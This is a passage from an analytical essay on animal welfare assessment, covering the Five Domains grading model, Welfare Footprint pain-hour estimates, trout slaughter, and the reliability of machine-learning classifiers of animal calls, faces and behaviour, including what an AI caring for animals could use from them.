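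The 1994 version listed only thirst, hunger, anxiety, fear, pain and "distress". Mellor kept the list short because many scientists did not yet accept that they should study animals' feelings. Later versions added feelings such as breathlessness, nausea, boredom and loneliness, and the 2015 version added pleasures. The 2020 version renamed the second domain "physical environment" and the fourth "behavioural interactions". Assessors now consider separately how an animal interacts with its surroundings, with other animals and with people.

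The model distinguishes feelings that come from inside the body from those that come from the animal's situation. Hunger, thirst and pain push an animal to correct a problem in its body, and relieving them mostly returns it to neutral. Boredom, fear and loneliness come from how the animal perceives its surroundings, and better surroundings can replace them with interest or companionship. A healthy, well-fed hen in a bare cage might therefore do well in the first and third domains but still have little to enjoy.

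*Updating the Five Provisions* (Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor, 2026) describes the reasoning in two steps. An assessor first works out what an observation shows about the animal's body or its freedom to act, and then infers a specific feeling. For example, a cow's thinness may show that she is eating too little, from which the assessor infers hunger. Evidence from the animal counts for more than evidence about its surroundings. An empty trough means a cow may be thirsty, whereas searching for water is a sign that she is thirsty now. The second step is only as reliable as the validation of the sign used, and the fifth domain, mental state, has no signs of its own.

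### Grading a farm dog

Littlewood and Mellor (2016) apply the whole procedure to Jess, a fictional sheepdog, in *Changes in the Welfare of an Injured Working Farm Dog*. Because they invented the facts, the example shows how assessors reason but not whether their grades are right.

Assessors grade harm as A (none), B (low), C1 (mild), C2 (moderate), D1 (marked), D2 (severe) or E (very severe). They grade benefit on a separate scale of 0, +, ++ and +++. To grade benefits from behaviour, they look at the opportunities an animal has and how much it uses them. They give no credit for unused opportunities, so a dog that ignores a yard full of toys gets a 0 for the toys.

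At the start of the story, Jess lives in a kennel and herds sheep.

| Domain | Evidence | Feelings inferred | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | One small meal a day; little muscle; water bowl sometimes empty in summer | Hunger, some thirst | C1 | 0 |
| Environment | Hard kennel floor, smell of excrement, heat and cold; fresh air at work | Discomfort, partly offset by comfort | B | 0 |
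| Health | Fit and uninjured; fleas in warm months | Itching; vitality | B | ++ |
| Behaviour | Kennelled 70% of the time, where she paces and barks; herding for the other 30% | Frustration, boredom, helplessness; pleasure in herding and praise | C1 | + |
| Mental state overall | | | C1 | + |

Jess then catches a hind leg in barbed wire and severs a tendon. She probably feels pain, panic and helplessness, and Littlewood and Mellor grade this stage D2 for harm and 0 for benefit. A vet amputates the leg, and a family adopts her. Once she has settled in, with another dog for company and a few sheep to herd, her grades are A for harm and +++ for benefit.

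The grades depend on judgement at several points. Littlewood and Mellor say that Jess's harm would rise from C1 to C2 if she spent 80 percent of her time in the kennel, to D1 at 90 percent and to D2 if she never left it. The order is sensible, but the percentages aren't based on any measurement. They also don't combine benefits the same way at each stage. Before the accident, Jess's overall grade is +, which is lower than her best benefit grade, the ++ for health. In her new home, her overall grade is +++, the same as her best grade, which is for behaviour.

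Even the harm and benefit scales are not fully separate. Littlewood and Mellor grade the benefit of Jess's farm work as ++, then lower it to + because of the hours she spends in the kennel, which they have already counted as a harm. If she spent 80 percent of her time there, they would lower the benefit to 0, although she would still be herding for 40 percent of daylight hours and presumably enjoying it. Subtracting the harm from the benefit would therefore count the kennel twice.

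### Why the grades cannot be added

Letters like these form an ordinal scale, with no fixed distances between the grades. Mellor (2017), in *Operational Details of the Five Domains Model and Its Key Applications*, calls the grades "ordinal, i.e., qualitative, which precludes quantitative comparisons". He and his colleagues rejected numbers from the beginning so that nobody would average them instead of thinking through the assessment.

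Suppose an adviser ignores this and compares two pens for pigs. In the first pen, the pigs have a serious health problem but no other problems. In the second, they are healthy, but the floor is uncomfortable and they have little to do. The adviser could number the grades A to E as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Someone who thinks severe harms are much worse than moderate ones could use 0, 1, 2, 5, 10. The letters give only the order of the grades, and both sets of numbers preserve it.

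| | Nutrition | Environment | Health | Behaviour | Total with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total with 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pen | A | A | D | A | 3 | 5 |
| Second pen | A | C | A | C | 4 | 4 |

The first pen does less harm under the first set of numbers but more under the second. Dividing the totals by four to get averages doesn't change either ranking. Examining the pigs more carefully wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the two advisers agree on every grade. They disagree about how much worse a D is than a C, which the grades don't measure.

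Some comparisons don't depend on the numbers, such as when one pen is at least as good as another in every domain. Assessors can also take the worst grade as the overall grade, as a protocol for wild horses usually does and as Littlewood and Mellor in effect do for Jess's harms. This method uses only the order of the grades, though it assumes that a D for health is about as bad as a D for behaviour. But it ignores every grade except the worst, so a pig with one D and a pig with four would get the same result.

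Mellor gives further reasons why the grades can't be added up to measure an animal's quality of life. Nobody knows how much hunger matters compared with fear, for one animal or between animals, or how an animal's memory of past feelings affects it now. Assessors can grade only the feelings they can identify. They also judge harm by suffering but benefit by how far an animal uses its opportunities, so a + does not cancel a C.

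The model's developers haven't always kept to this rule. For friendly contact with people, Mellor and colleagues score frequency, variety, duration and form from 0 to 3 each and add the scores, giving a total between 4 and 12 unless one of them is zero. They call the total merely a guide, meaningful only for following the same situation over time. Even then, if a keeper's visits become more frequent (from 1 to 2) but shorter (from 3 to 2), the total stays the same, and nothing shows that the animal is just as well off.

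### The dispute over panels and scores

In practice, many people have turned the grades into scores. Hampton, Hemsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model*, reviewed published studies that used the model to assess and rank treatments of animals, many of them ways of killing pests. Typically, an organiser assembles a panel of scientists or interested parties, gives them a summary of the literature, and has them score each treatment.

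One of these scores was 4D, for shooting wild camels in the chest from the ground. The 4 rates suffering before death on a scale of 0 to 5, and the D rates suffering from the manner of death on a scale of A to H. We can't tell from these scores whether this method is better or worse than one scored 3E, because nobody has established how much suffering before death equals one step on the A to H scale. Hampton co-wrote the camel study, and he and his colleagues include it among the studies that misused the model or failed to recognize its limits.

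They first object that few studies report how the organisers chose the panel, whose members may have a stake in the result. Zoo staff, for example, may favour their zoo's existing practices. If the panel has to reach a consensus, the most forceful member may decide it. Some organisers avoid this by collecting scores privately and reporting the median, which also suits ordinal grades because it depends only on their order.

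Hampton and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether a second panel would give the same scores, or whether the same panel would do so a year later. Littlewood and Mellor invented Jess's circumstances, yet they describe the dog's first days in her new home as C1 with a + in one passage and as C2 with a 0 in another. Given this inconsistency within one paper, different panels could well disagree about real camels.

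Panels also combine scores from different domains without explaining the weights, and many give no measure of uncertainty. A few ask members to rate their confidence, but it isn't always clear what the ratings are based on. Some panels judge a method by its written procedure, but the suffering depends on how people actually carry it out and how often it goes wrong. A panel that looks at one species can also miss the effects on others. For example, one assessment covered 14 ways of controlling rodents but not the poisoning of wild animals that eat poisoned rodents.

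Hampton and colleagues still value the model as a way of thinking about welfare. They recommend publishing how panel members were chosen and what they read, running two panels and comparing the results, and explaining any weights. They also point to Welfare Quality, a European assessment system whose formula limits how far good results on some measures can make up for bad results on others. That limit is also an ethical choice, but readers can see it in the formula.

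Mellor, the model's principal architect, replied with Littlewood and Beausoleil in 2026. They distinguish using the framework to assess welfare, which means inferring what animals feel, from using it to plan care, which means listing what people should provide, such as fresh water, a comfortable place to lie and company. For planning, they recommend a companion framework called the Five Provisions, which doesn't score anything, so none of the criticisms apply to it. For assessment, they say that some criticisms concern particular scoring protocols, and that others, including the difficulty of combining indicators, apply to any assessment with several dimensions. They think careful reporting of the process, the evidence and the assessors' confidence can largely address these concerns.

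The reply by Littlewood and colleagues is right about planning. A farmer doesn't need to know how thirst compares with boredom to see that cows should have water and something to do. But the reply is less convincing about assessment. Even if a panel carefully reports how it reached its grades, only a second panel could show whether they are repeatable. Littlewood and colleagues also describe several comparisons of pest-control methods as rigorous uses of the model, including some that Hampton and colleagues had discussed in their critique. Other frameworks have the same problem with combining indicators, so an AI developer wouldn't solve it by switching to one of them.

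The model therefore seems sound for organizing evidence and making sure assessors overlook nothing important. A grade for a single problem, such as severe hunger, can also be reasonable if it is based on validated signs from the animal. Overall rankings of different methods deserve much less trust unless one method is better in every domain or separate panels agree.

### Counting hours in pain

The Welfare Footprint method replaces the overall grade with an estimate of time spent in "Pain", which its developers define as any unpleasant feeling, including fear, hunger and frustration. They divide Pain into four intensities: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating.

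The categories are defined mainly by how much a feeling disrupts behaviour. According to the Welfare Footprint Institute's *Pain Intensity Categories*, an animal in hurtful pain can still eat and forage but is likely to do so less, and probably won't do things with no immediate benefit. Disabling pain is continuously distressing, takes priority over most other behaviour and prevents most enjoyment. *Pain-Track*, a paper that introduced the method's notation, explains that the categories are verbal because people use numerical pain scores inconsistently and because the numbers imply equal steps that nobody has shown to be equal.

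Analysts start with the animals' circumstances, such as a type of cage, and identify how these affect the animals' bodies and minds. They then list the resulting unpleasant feelings and make a timeline for each, divided wherever the intensity is likely to change. *The Welfare Impact of Heat Stress in South American Beef Cattle*, a 2026 study, divided each hot day in this way, using signs such as the point at which cattle stop trying to cool themselves. It covered only the discomfort of being too hot, not any illness the heat might cause.

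For each segment, the analysts estimate how long it lasts and how likely each intensity is. Suppose a hen injures her foot and the analysts make the following estimates.

| Segment | Length | Annoying | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the injury | 2 hours | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Healing | 20 hours | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected time in pain | 22 hours | 8 hours | 12.6 hours | 1.4 hours | 0 hours |

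If *d*<sub>*s*</sub> is the length of segment *s*, and *p*<sub>*sk*</sub> is the probability that the pain in that segment has intensity *k*, the expected time at that intensity is

*T*<sub>*k*</sub> = sum of *d*<sub>*s*</sub> × *p*<sub>*sk*</sub> over all segments.

Multiplying the expected time in pain by the proportion of animals affected gives an average for the whole group. If one hen in ten has this injury, the flock averages 0.14 hours of disabling pain per hen. But there may be no hen that spends exactly the expected time in pain. If the first two hours are either disabling throughout or hurtful throughout, each injured hen has either two hours of disabling pain or none, rather than the expected 1.4 hours.

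Estimates of time in pain have two advantages over a panel's overall score. Hours can be added, unlike letter grades, because two hours are twice as long as one and zero hours means no pain. Analysts can also replace a single estimate, such as the length of the healing period, when a better study appears.

The entries in the body of the table depend on expert judgement. In its instructions for analysts, the Welfare Footprint Project describes the central task as "developing hypotheses for the intensity and duration" of each feeling. The evidence may include behaviour, hormones and the effects of painkillers, but none of these directly gives a score such as "70 percent disabling", so an analyst has to decide what score the evidence supports. The questions that Hampton and colleagues ask about panels apply to that analyst too. Recording every estimate helps others find the ones they disagree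 with, but two teams of analysts may still reach different estimates.

### Trout killed in air

The method's best-known result is an estimate of how long rainbow trout are in pain as they suffocate out of water, a common way of killing farmed fish. Researchers at the Welfare Footprint Institute published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. *Study measures fish suffering during slaughter*, an article from the trade association Global Seafood Alliance, reports an average of about ten minutes of intense pain per fish. *Fish experience excruciating pain during slaughter, a new study confirms*, from the animal advocacy group Species Unite, gives a range of 1.9 to 21.7 minutes of "moderate to excruciating" pain.

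The top of the range is more than 11 times the bottom, and both ends depend on judgements about duration and intensity. A trout's suffering ends when it loses consciousness, but that moment is hard to time because a fish can stop moving while still conscious. Lambert, Gräns and colleagues (2026), in *Stunning methods in aquaculture slaughter and their implications for fish welfare*, identify the lack of reliable species-specific signs of consciousness as a major limitation of research on slaughter.

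On the intensity of pain, Lambert and colleagues cite a Welfare Footprint analysis that used seven lines of evidence and concluded that fish probably experience disabling or excruciating pain when they first leave the water. Their own review also suggests that air is very bad for fish, since most species struggle violently in it and later avoid places where they have experienced it. In one experiment on trout that had just exercised to exhaustion, 88 percent of those left in the water were alive 12 hours later, compared with 62 percent after 30 seconds in air and 28 percent after 60 seconds.

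This is strong evidence of harm and fairly good evidence of aversion. It is much weaker evidence that the pain is disabling rather than merely hurtful, because death rates measure damage to the body and unconscious reflexes can produce struggling. The review agrees with the trout estimate, but the two are not fully independent because the fish biologist Lynne Sneddon is an author of both. The range also stops well short of zero, so it evidently depends on the assumption that trout feel pain. A one in five chance that they don't would reduce the expected ten minutes to eight.

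An estimate with a wide range can still be enough to make a decision. If a stunning method made trout unconscious at once, it would prevent about two minutes of pain even on the lowest estimate. But Lambert and colleagues find significant welfare concerns with every current method of stunning. Electrical stunning can paralyse a fish without making it unconscious, and crowding and handling the fish beforehand also cause suffering. A fair comparison would also need a timeline of pain for stunning, including for fish that it fails to make unconscious.

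The trout figure also combines minutes of quite different severity into one range for "moderate to excruciating" pain, which makes the separate intensities easy to lose. *Some fish feel excruciating pain for up to 20 minutes after catch*, in The Independent, describes the result as 2 to 20 minutes of excruciating pain, which would be far worse than the same time spread over several intensities.

### What an AI could take from each method

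An AI could use the Five Domains model as a checklist. *Introducing the Mellorater* (Wilkins, McGreevy and colleagues, 2024) describes a phone app that works this way. Owners rate how far they agree with 18 statements about their animal's food, surroundings, health and interactions, and how confident they are in each answer. The app shows which areas need attention and how they have changed, but deliberately gives no overall score. Wilkins and colleagues don't present it as a validated measure of welfare, because it depends on the owner's judgement. A similar list could still show an AI running a barn what it was failing to consider. For example, the AI might have good data on temperature and lameness but none on whether a bullied hen can get away from the others.

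The model can rank options in the easy cases, where one is at least as good as the other in every domain. Its letter grades aren't quantities, so if an AI converted them into numbers, its choice between the two pig pens would depend on an arbitrary numbering.

The Welfare Footprint method does supply quantities, but it gives four for each option, one for the time spent at each intensity of pain. According to the Welfare Footprint Institute's *welfare assessments* page, the method reports intensity, duration and the proportion of animals affected without combining them into a single score. An AI that needed one number would have to decide how many minutes of disabling pain are as bad as a minute of excruciating pain, because the intensities, like Mellor's letters, give only a ranking and don't measure how much worse one level is than another.

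Suppose one way of killing a fish causes one minute of excruciating pain and another causes eight minutes of disabling pain. The first method is better if excruciating pain is five times as bad per minute as disabling pain, but the second is better if it is ten times as bad. The Welfare Footprint Institute acknowledges that intensity is hard to balance against duration, but says that knowing the total time at each intensity is already enough to rank most sources of suffering on farms. This is plausible wherever the worse option involves at least as much excruciating pain, at least as much pain that is disabling or worse, and so on down the scale, because any weights that rise with intensity then give the same ranking.

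Comparing species requires a further assumption about how bad the same category of pain is for each. The institute's categories describe how much a feeling takes over an animal's behaviour, and a feeling could take over a trout's behaviour completely without being as bad as one that does the same to a pig. Nobody has measured whether an hour of disabling pain is equally bad for both, so counting the hours equally would assume the answer.

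When its answer depends on the weights, an AI could report the weight at which the answer changes. In the example of the two ways of killing fish, the first method is better unless a minute of excruciating pain is worse than eight minutes of disabling pain. People could then debate that comparison directly, which they couldn't do if the AI gave only a single score with an undisclosed weight of five or ten.

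## Machine monitoring of animal feelings

Expert scorers can assess a type of cage or a method of slaughter, but they can't watch every hen in a barn all day. Microphones and cameras can record continuously, and researchers have trained computer programs to classify the recordings by how the animals supposedly feel. An AI that looked after animals would probably rely on such programs, because it would need to know how its animals were faring that day, not just how animals usually fare in that kind of barn.

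The programs often score above 80 or 90 percent in their developers' tests. The meaning of such a score depends on how the developers decided whether the animal in each recording felt good or bad.

### How a program learns to classify a call

In most of these systems, a sensor, usually a microphone or camera, records the animals. Developers cut the recording into short examples, such as single calls, and turn each example into numbers. These can be measurements the developers choose, called features, such as how long a call lasts and how high it is. Developers can instead give a neural network the whole call as a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. The network then produces its own numbers, called a learned representation. These numbers may capture details that nobody thought to measure, but they are harder to interpret.

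Each example also needs a label, such as "negative" for a call recorded during castration. During training, the computer adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The developers then run the classifier on examples kept out of training and count how many outputs match the labels.

Some developers start with a network that others have already trained on many kinds of sound. Restrepo, Herter and Fischer (2026), in *Alarming pig vocalization-based prediction using the self-supervised BEATs model*, adapted one such network to separate pig calls from farm noise and then sort the calls into "alarming" and "non-alarming". Using a pretrained network reduces the number of labelled calls a project needs, but somebody still has to decide which calls are alarming.

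The final test should use animals that were not in the training set. If researchers record one piglet only during castration and another only while it suckles, a classifier could learn to tell the two voices apart. It could then classify every further call from these piglets correctly, yet be useless on a third piglet. The same problem arises if the researchers record all the castrations in one room and all the suckling in another, because the classifier could learn to tell the rooms apart by their echo.

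### Where the labels come from

Many researchers label a recording by its context, treating every call during castration as negative and every call during suckling as positive. This takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to judge the calls by ear, but it assumes that the researchers know how each situation feels and that it feels the same to every animal throughout. It also gives different feelings the same label. In one experiment, researchers held piglets as if to castrate them but touched them only with the blunt side of the scalpel. If researchers label calls from both the real and the sham procedure as negative, those labels don't train a classifier to separate the pain of the cut from the fear of being held.

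Researchers can instead ask people for the labels. Tallet and colleagues (2013), in *Encoding of Situations in the Vocal Repertoire of Piglets (Sus scrofa)*, asked experts to judge how negative 11 situations were for piglets. The experts largely agreed on the order, from castration as the most negative to the period after nursing as the least. Their agreement shows that they had similar beliefs about piglets, but those beliefs could still be wrong. A classifier trained on human scores learns to reproduce human judgement, including any shared mistakes.

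To label pain, researchers can use a known treatment, such as an operation or an injection that causes inflammation. This is usually the best of the three sources of labels, because an injury gives a physical reason to expect pain. But researchers have to assume that the animal is in pain for as long as the label applies. The classifier may also detect some other effect of the treatment, such as a stiff leg that no longer hurts.

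Researchers make much the same assumptions when they validate an indicator by hand, and training a classifier on thousands of examples doesn't test them. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong about what the animals felt, a classifier that matches every label will be wrong about feelings 10 percent of the time, and one that is always right about feelings will score only 90 percent. A classifier trained on enough data may learn to ignore many random errors, but it will learn systematic ones, such as a wrong label on every call from a bare pen.

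### Pig calls from birth to slaughter

*Classification of pig calls produced from birth to slaughter* (Briefer, Sypherd and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,414 calls from 411 pigs in 19 kinds of situation, using recordings pooled by sixteen researchers from several European countries. The University of Copenhagen's *Pig grunts reveal their emotions* lists huddling with littermates, nursing and running freely among the positive situations, and missed nursing, fights, castration and waiting in a slaughterhouse among the negative ones. The researchers assigned these labels by what they call "intuitive inference", counting a situation as positive if pigs seek it out and it would have improved their chances of survival or reproduction in the wild, and as negative if pigs avoid it and it would have reduced those chances.

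A statistical method that used four features of each call, including its length, matched the valence label for 85 percent of the calls used to set it up, but for only 62 percent of other calls, where chance was about 50 percent. A neural network that used whole spectrograms matched the valence label for 91.5 percent of the calls in its test set, and a second network identified the situation for 81.5 percent.

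About 69 percent of the calls were negative, so a program that always answered "negative" would have scored 69 percent. The network clearly did better, but its test was easier than it looks because the researchers randomly assigned individual calls, rather than pigs, to the training and test sets. With an average of 18 calls per pig, nearly every pig in the test set would also have been in the training set. The researchers also kept whichever version of the network scored highest on the test calls, which tends to inflate the result slightly.

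The network may also have picked up differences between recording sites. All the slaughterhouse calls came from one French slaughterhouse on three mornings. When the researchers mapped how the second network grouped the calls, those from piglets reunited with their mothers or littermates fell into separate clusters, and two teams had recorded reunions using slightly different methods. Briefer and colleagues concluded from further analyses that background noise probably didn't affect the classification. A more demanding test would be to train the network on recordings from all but one of the teams and test it on the remaining team's recordings.

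Even a network that ignored the background might recognize situations rather than feelings. Each situation has a fixed valence label, so a program that identifies a castration call as a castration call also gets its valence right. Suppose a program identified the situation for 81.5 percent of calls and, for the rest, guessed "negative" 69 percent of the time. It would be right about 57 percent of those guesses, which gives a total of

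0.815 + (0.185 × 0.57) = 0.92.

The valence network achieved about that score, which it could have done by recognizing 19 familiar situations without detecting anything the bad ones have in common. Researchers could test this by leaving a whole situation, such as fighting, out of the training set and checking whether the network still classified the fight calls as negative.

The best evidence for a more general sign of valence comes from a simple measurement, call length. Both grunts and squeals were shorter in positive situations, and the valence label accounted for 27 to 30 percent of the variation in length. Tallet and colleagues had also found that calls were longer in situations that experts judged worse, though none of the other seven features they measured followed the experts' ranking. But length could reflect something other than unpleasantness, such as how urgently a piglet needs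 its mother.

### One classifier for seven species

If related animals express feelings in similar ways, one classifier might work for many of them. Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations*, trained a classifier on calls from cows, sheep, goats, pigs, wild boars, horses and Przewalski's horses, a wild species. They had 3,181 calls and used 17 features of each. They labelled the calls by context, supported by the animals' behaviour and, for the domestic species, by bodily measurements.

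Lefèvre and colleagues also took more care than most to separate valence from arousal. Paul and Mendl note in their review that vocal features track arousal more reliably than valence, in people and apparently in other mammals. A classifier trained on calls from castration and suckling might therefore detect little more than how aroused the piglets are. Lefèvre and colleagues used only contact calls, which animals make to keep in touch with each other. They excluded situations that cause extreme arousal and included both calmer and more excited situations of each valence.

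The classifier's answers matched the labels for 89.5 percent of the 904 test calls.

| Label | Classified as positive | Classified as negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 126 | 42 | 168 |
| Negative | 53 | 683 | 736 |

Of the 904 test calls, 736 were negative, so a program that always answered "negative" would have been right 81.4 percent of the time. The classifier improved on this by only about eight percentage points.

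Balanced accuracy corrects for the unequal numbers by calculating the success rate separately for each label and averaging the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (126/168 + 683/736) = ½ × (75.0% + 92.8%) = 83.9%.

The program that always answered "negative" would get none of the positive calls right and all of the negative ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. The classifier's balanced accuracy was much higher, so it had learned something about the calls.

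Neither figure shows how well the classifier would work on a farm, because false alarms make up a larger share of its negative classifications when few calls are negative. In the test, 94 percent of the calls it classified as negative were labeled negative. If only 10 percent of the calls in a barn were negative and the classifier made errors at the same rates, that figure would fall to about 29 percent.

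The calls in the test set came from animals that were not in the training set, which is a strength. However, the researchers tried different ways of dividing the animals between the two sets and chose one that maximized the classifier's performance. They also chose features that earlier studies of these same calls had linked to valence. Both choices probably made the classifier perform better in the test than it would on new recordings. All seven species were also in the training set, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier would work on other species.

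Across the species, positive calls tended to be shorter, with a steadier pitch and less energy at high frequencies. The pig studies also found that positive calls tended to be shorter. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the studies had researchers in common, and every study inferred valence mainly from the situation.

### What people hear in the same kinds of calls

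Winters and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can people hear how a pig feels?* that nobody knows what such classifiers use. They might detect feelings, general patterns of sound, or merely the categories that researchers trained them on. To investigate, Winters and colleagues took more than 2,000 clips, with the context of each recording, from an online database of pig calls. They played some of the clips to people who had no other information.

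In the first experiment, 224 people each sorted 40 clips into groups and named the groups. Their groupings were far from random and resembled the structure that a neural network found in the spectrograms. People with experience of pigs, including farmers, sorted the clips in almost the same way as everyone else, though they used more specialized words. Only about one in five of the group names referred to a feeling.

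In the second experiment, 159 people each heard 25 clips. For each clip, they chose one of 18 contexts or "no idea", then rated the call from very negative to very positive. They chose the right context 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for random guessing. Excluding neutral ratings, their ratings matched the valence label 60.1 percent of the time. Scimex's *Can you pick a happy pig just from their grunts?* reports a similar earlier result, with online listeners right about 55 percent of the time for horses, goats, pigs and wild boars.

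The 60.1 percent depended mainly on extreme situations such as castration, restraint and fighting. Once the researchers removed these, listeners' ratings no longer agreed with the labels. Listeners even rated calls from a barren pen with a concrete floor slightly better than calls from a pen enriched with straw.

These results don't show that the classifiers are wrong. A network may use details that people can't hear, and it learns from thousands of labelled calls. Briefer's network identified the situation for 81.5 percent of calls, about ten times the listeners' success rate, although the tests differed. The human groupings also resemble the network's, which is good evidence that pig calls contain real patterns.

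But the study weakens the case for treating those patterns as signs of valence. If listeners had agreed with the labels for milder situations, that would have independently supported both the labels and the classifiers. Without that agreement, the high scores show only that the classifiers can reproduce the labels.

Several things could explain why listeners did not rate the calls from the straw pen more highly. The pigs may not have minded the bare pen for the short time they were in it. They may have minded it without sounding any different, or they may have sounded different in a way that people can't hear. More recordings wouldn't settle which explanation is right, but a choice experiment could help. If the same pigs consistently chose straw and worked hard to reach it, the "positive" label would have some support apart from human intuition. Researchers could then test whether any classifier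 detected the difference in new pigs.

This matters because an AI doesn't need a classifier to know that castrating a piglet without an anaesthetic is bad for it. The harder decisions concern things like flooring, crowding and boredom, where the difference in feeling is smaller and the animals may not call out at all. Winters and colleagues consider sound most promising for detecting emergencies, such as fights or piglets trapped under a sow. For broader assessments, they recommend combining it with measures of behaviour, health, physiology and barn conditions.

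### Labels from a formula

Pig researchers at least base their labels on something outside the sound. Huang and Situ (2025), in *Beyond Discrete Categories*, computed most of theirs from the sound itself. They wanted to predict valence and arousal from dogs' barks, partly for use in a commercial "pet emotion translator". Their labels for arousal came from loudness alone. For valence they used the formula

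valence = 0.45*c* − 0.35*r* + 0.25*z* + *b*,

where *c* is how much of the sound's energy is at high frequencies, *r* is its loudness, *z* is a rough measure of noisiness, and *b* is an adjustment for the emotion that annotators had assigned to the bark. They scaled the first three to run from −1 to 1. The adjustment was +0.14 for "excited" and −0.18 for "fearful".

Loudness therefore affects the label more than the dog's emotion does. When a bark is average in pitch and noisiness, *c* and *z* are both zero. A very loud bark of this kind from an excited dog gets a valence of −0.35 + 0.14 = −0.21, which counts as unpleasant. A very quiet one from a fearful dog gets 0.35 − 0.18 = 0.17, which counts as pleasant.

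The trained network's predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with these labels. This mostly shows that a network can learn a formula from examples of its results. Even that test was lenient. The developers made about 60 percent of the 42,553 recordings by changing the pitch or speed of others, and they divided the recordings at random, so versions of the same bark could end up in both training and testing.

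Huang and Situ recognized that their labels might be circular and tried to check them. They gave two language models, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini Pro 1.5, figures for the loudness, frequency, noisiness and duration of 500 barks, without the audio, and asked for ratings of valence and arousal. The models' average valence ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the labels. But the formula for the labels also uses loudness, frequency and noisiness. The agreement suggests that the models' training data contained similar assumptions about which sounds are pleasant, but it doesn't show that dogs feel that way.

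The other check was somewhat better. A veterinary behaviourist rated 200 of the recordings by ear, and the ratings were within 0.2 of the labels for 87.5 percent of them. That is still only one person's opinion. An owner who bought the translator could not easily discover that its output came from a formula.

### Pain in faces and movements

Pain is a better target for automated detection than general valence because researchers can label recordings by injury or treatment. Automation would also help because people find the signs of pain hard to see. Researchers have linked facial movements such as half-closed and fully closed blinks to pain and stress in horses, but finding them means going through video frame by frame.

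Alves, Møller-Skuldbøl and colleagues (2026), in *Horse Eye Blink Detection and Classification for Equine Affective State Assessment*, trained several programs to detect and classify horses' blinks. They measured success with an F1 score, which is high only if a program finds most of the blinks and most of its detections are correct. Averaged over open eyes, half-blinks and full blinks, the best program scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Six untrained people scored 0.76 on a smaller set of 22 fairly clear clips, often mistaking half-blinks for full ones. The best program made no mistakes on those clips.

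The program is therefore better than untrained people at spotting blinks, at least in this dataset of only six horses. It doesn't detect pain. Someone would still have to show how a horse's blinking changes with pain and whether dust, flies or tiredness have the same effect. Alves and colleagues present it mainly as a way to speed up the work of annotators, who could check the moments it flags.

Other researchers skip the individual movements and train a program to recognize pain from the whole video. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Animal Behavior Analysis*, filmed mice in a small bare cage for five minutes at a time, at intervals for up to three weeks, and collected 632 videos. Some mice had an injection of formalin, an irritant, in a hind paw, some had surgery that damaged nerves in a leg, and some were healthy. The researchers did not tell the program which behaviours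 to look for. The program represented the videos using a network trained on videos of people doing things like riding horses and playing tennis, because the researchers reasoned that human actions are varied enough to cover those of a mouse.

The program assigned 73 percent of the videos to the right group (inflammatory pain, nerve pain or no pain). Fifteen members of a biology laboratory, who had experience with mouse behaviour but no special training in this task, watched ten videos each. They were right 48 percent of the time, not much better than the 40 percent they could expect from calling every mouse healthy. When the task also included identifying the time since the injury, the program scored 48 percent and the people 21 percent.

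The comparison is fair evidence that the program picks up differences that experienced people miss. It is less clear that it would do so with new mice, because Chen and colleagues describe dividing up the videos but don't say that they kept all the videos of one mouse together. The labels are also accurate only if the mice were still in pain weeks after nerve surgery. The program often classified mice as healthy at two or three weeks. It may have missed their pain, or the pain may have faded while the label stayed the same.

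A test with gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, helps clarify what the program detects. The researchers gave some injured mice the drug, injected others with salt water, and filmed them all half an hour later. The table shows how often the program classified the mice as free of pain.

| Mice | No injection | Salt water | Gabapentin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalin in the paw | 31% | 56% | 59% |
| Nerve injury | 35% | 52% | 71% |

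In the mice with nerve injuries, the drug had a clearly larger effect than salt water. In the formalin mice, salt water worked almost as well as the drug. Chen and colleagues suggest that being held and injected may have changed how the mice behaved, or that salt water may relieve pain slightly. The first explanation seems more likely for the formalin mice, because salt water showed no benefit in a separate test of how sensitive their paws were to touch. If so, an AI using this program might conclude that picking mice up and injecting them with salt water relieves their pain. Only eight mice received salt water, so the exact figures are uncertain.

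Programs for cats have trouble with a more basic task, locating the body parts of animals they weren't trained on. *Cat Royale Comprehensive Dataset* (Hartley, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used more than 500 hours of video of three cats living with a robot arm that offered them toys. A widely used program for four-legged animals performed this task far below an acceptable standard on the footage until the researchers retrained it on about 50 hand-marked frames. Needing only 50 frames is encouraging, but a program has to locate a cat's body parts before it can judge the cat's posture.

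The researchers also favoured clips with a lot of movement and filtered out those that showed only one cat resting. This suits a dataset about actions, but it matters for welfare because a cat that lies still for hours may be contented or ill, and a program trained on these clips would have few examples of either to learn from.

### Asking a general-purpose model

Developers may not need to train a separate program for each species and sign. Multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, can attempt a new task from written instructions. *AI for One Welfare* includes a small test of this with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers gave it the Welfare Quality protocol's instructions and asked it to judge whether a cow's hind leg, hindquarter or udder was clean or dirty, with four example pictures for each body part. They then showed it eight new pictures of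 each part, half of them clean, and repeated every question ten times.

The model did best when the researchers cropped the images to the relevant part of the cow. Even then, it was right 71 percent of the time for hind legs, 62 percent for hindquarters and 52 percent for udders, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It recognized every dirty leg and hindquarter but also called most of the clean ones dirty, perhaps partly because of brown patches in the cows' coats.

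Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, so these error rates are probably out of date. The test is more useful as an example of how to check such a model. Cleanliness is one of the simplest signs in the protocol, and two experts had already labelled the pictures, so the researchers could see that the model was biased towards "dirty". If they had asked whether the cows were content, the model would have given equally fluent answers and explanations, but the researchers would have had no agreed answers to check them against.

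### On farms in 2026

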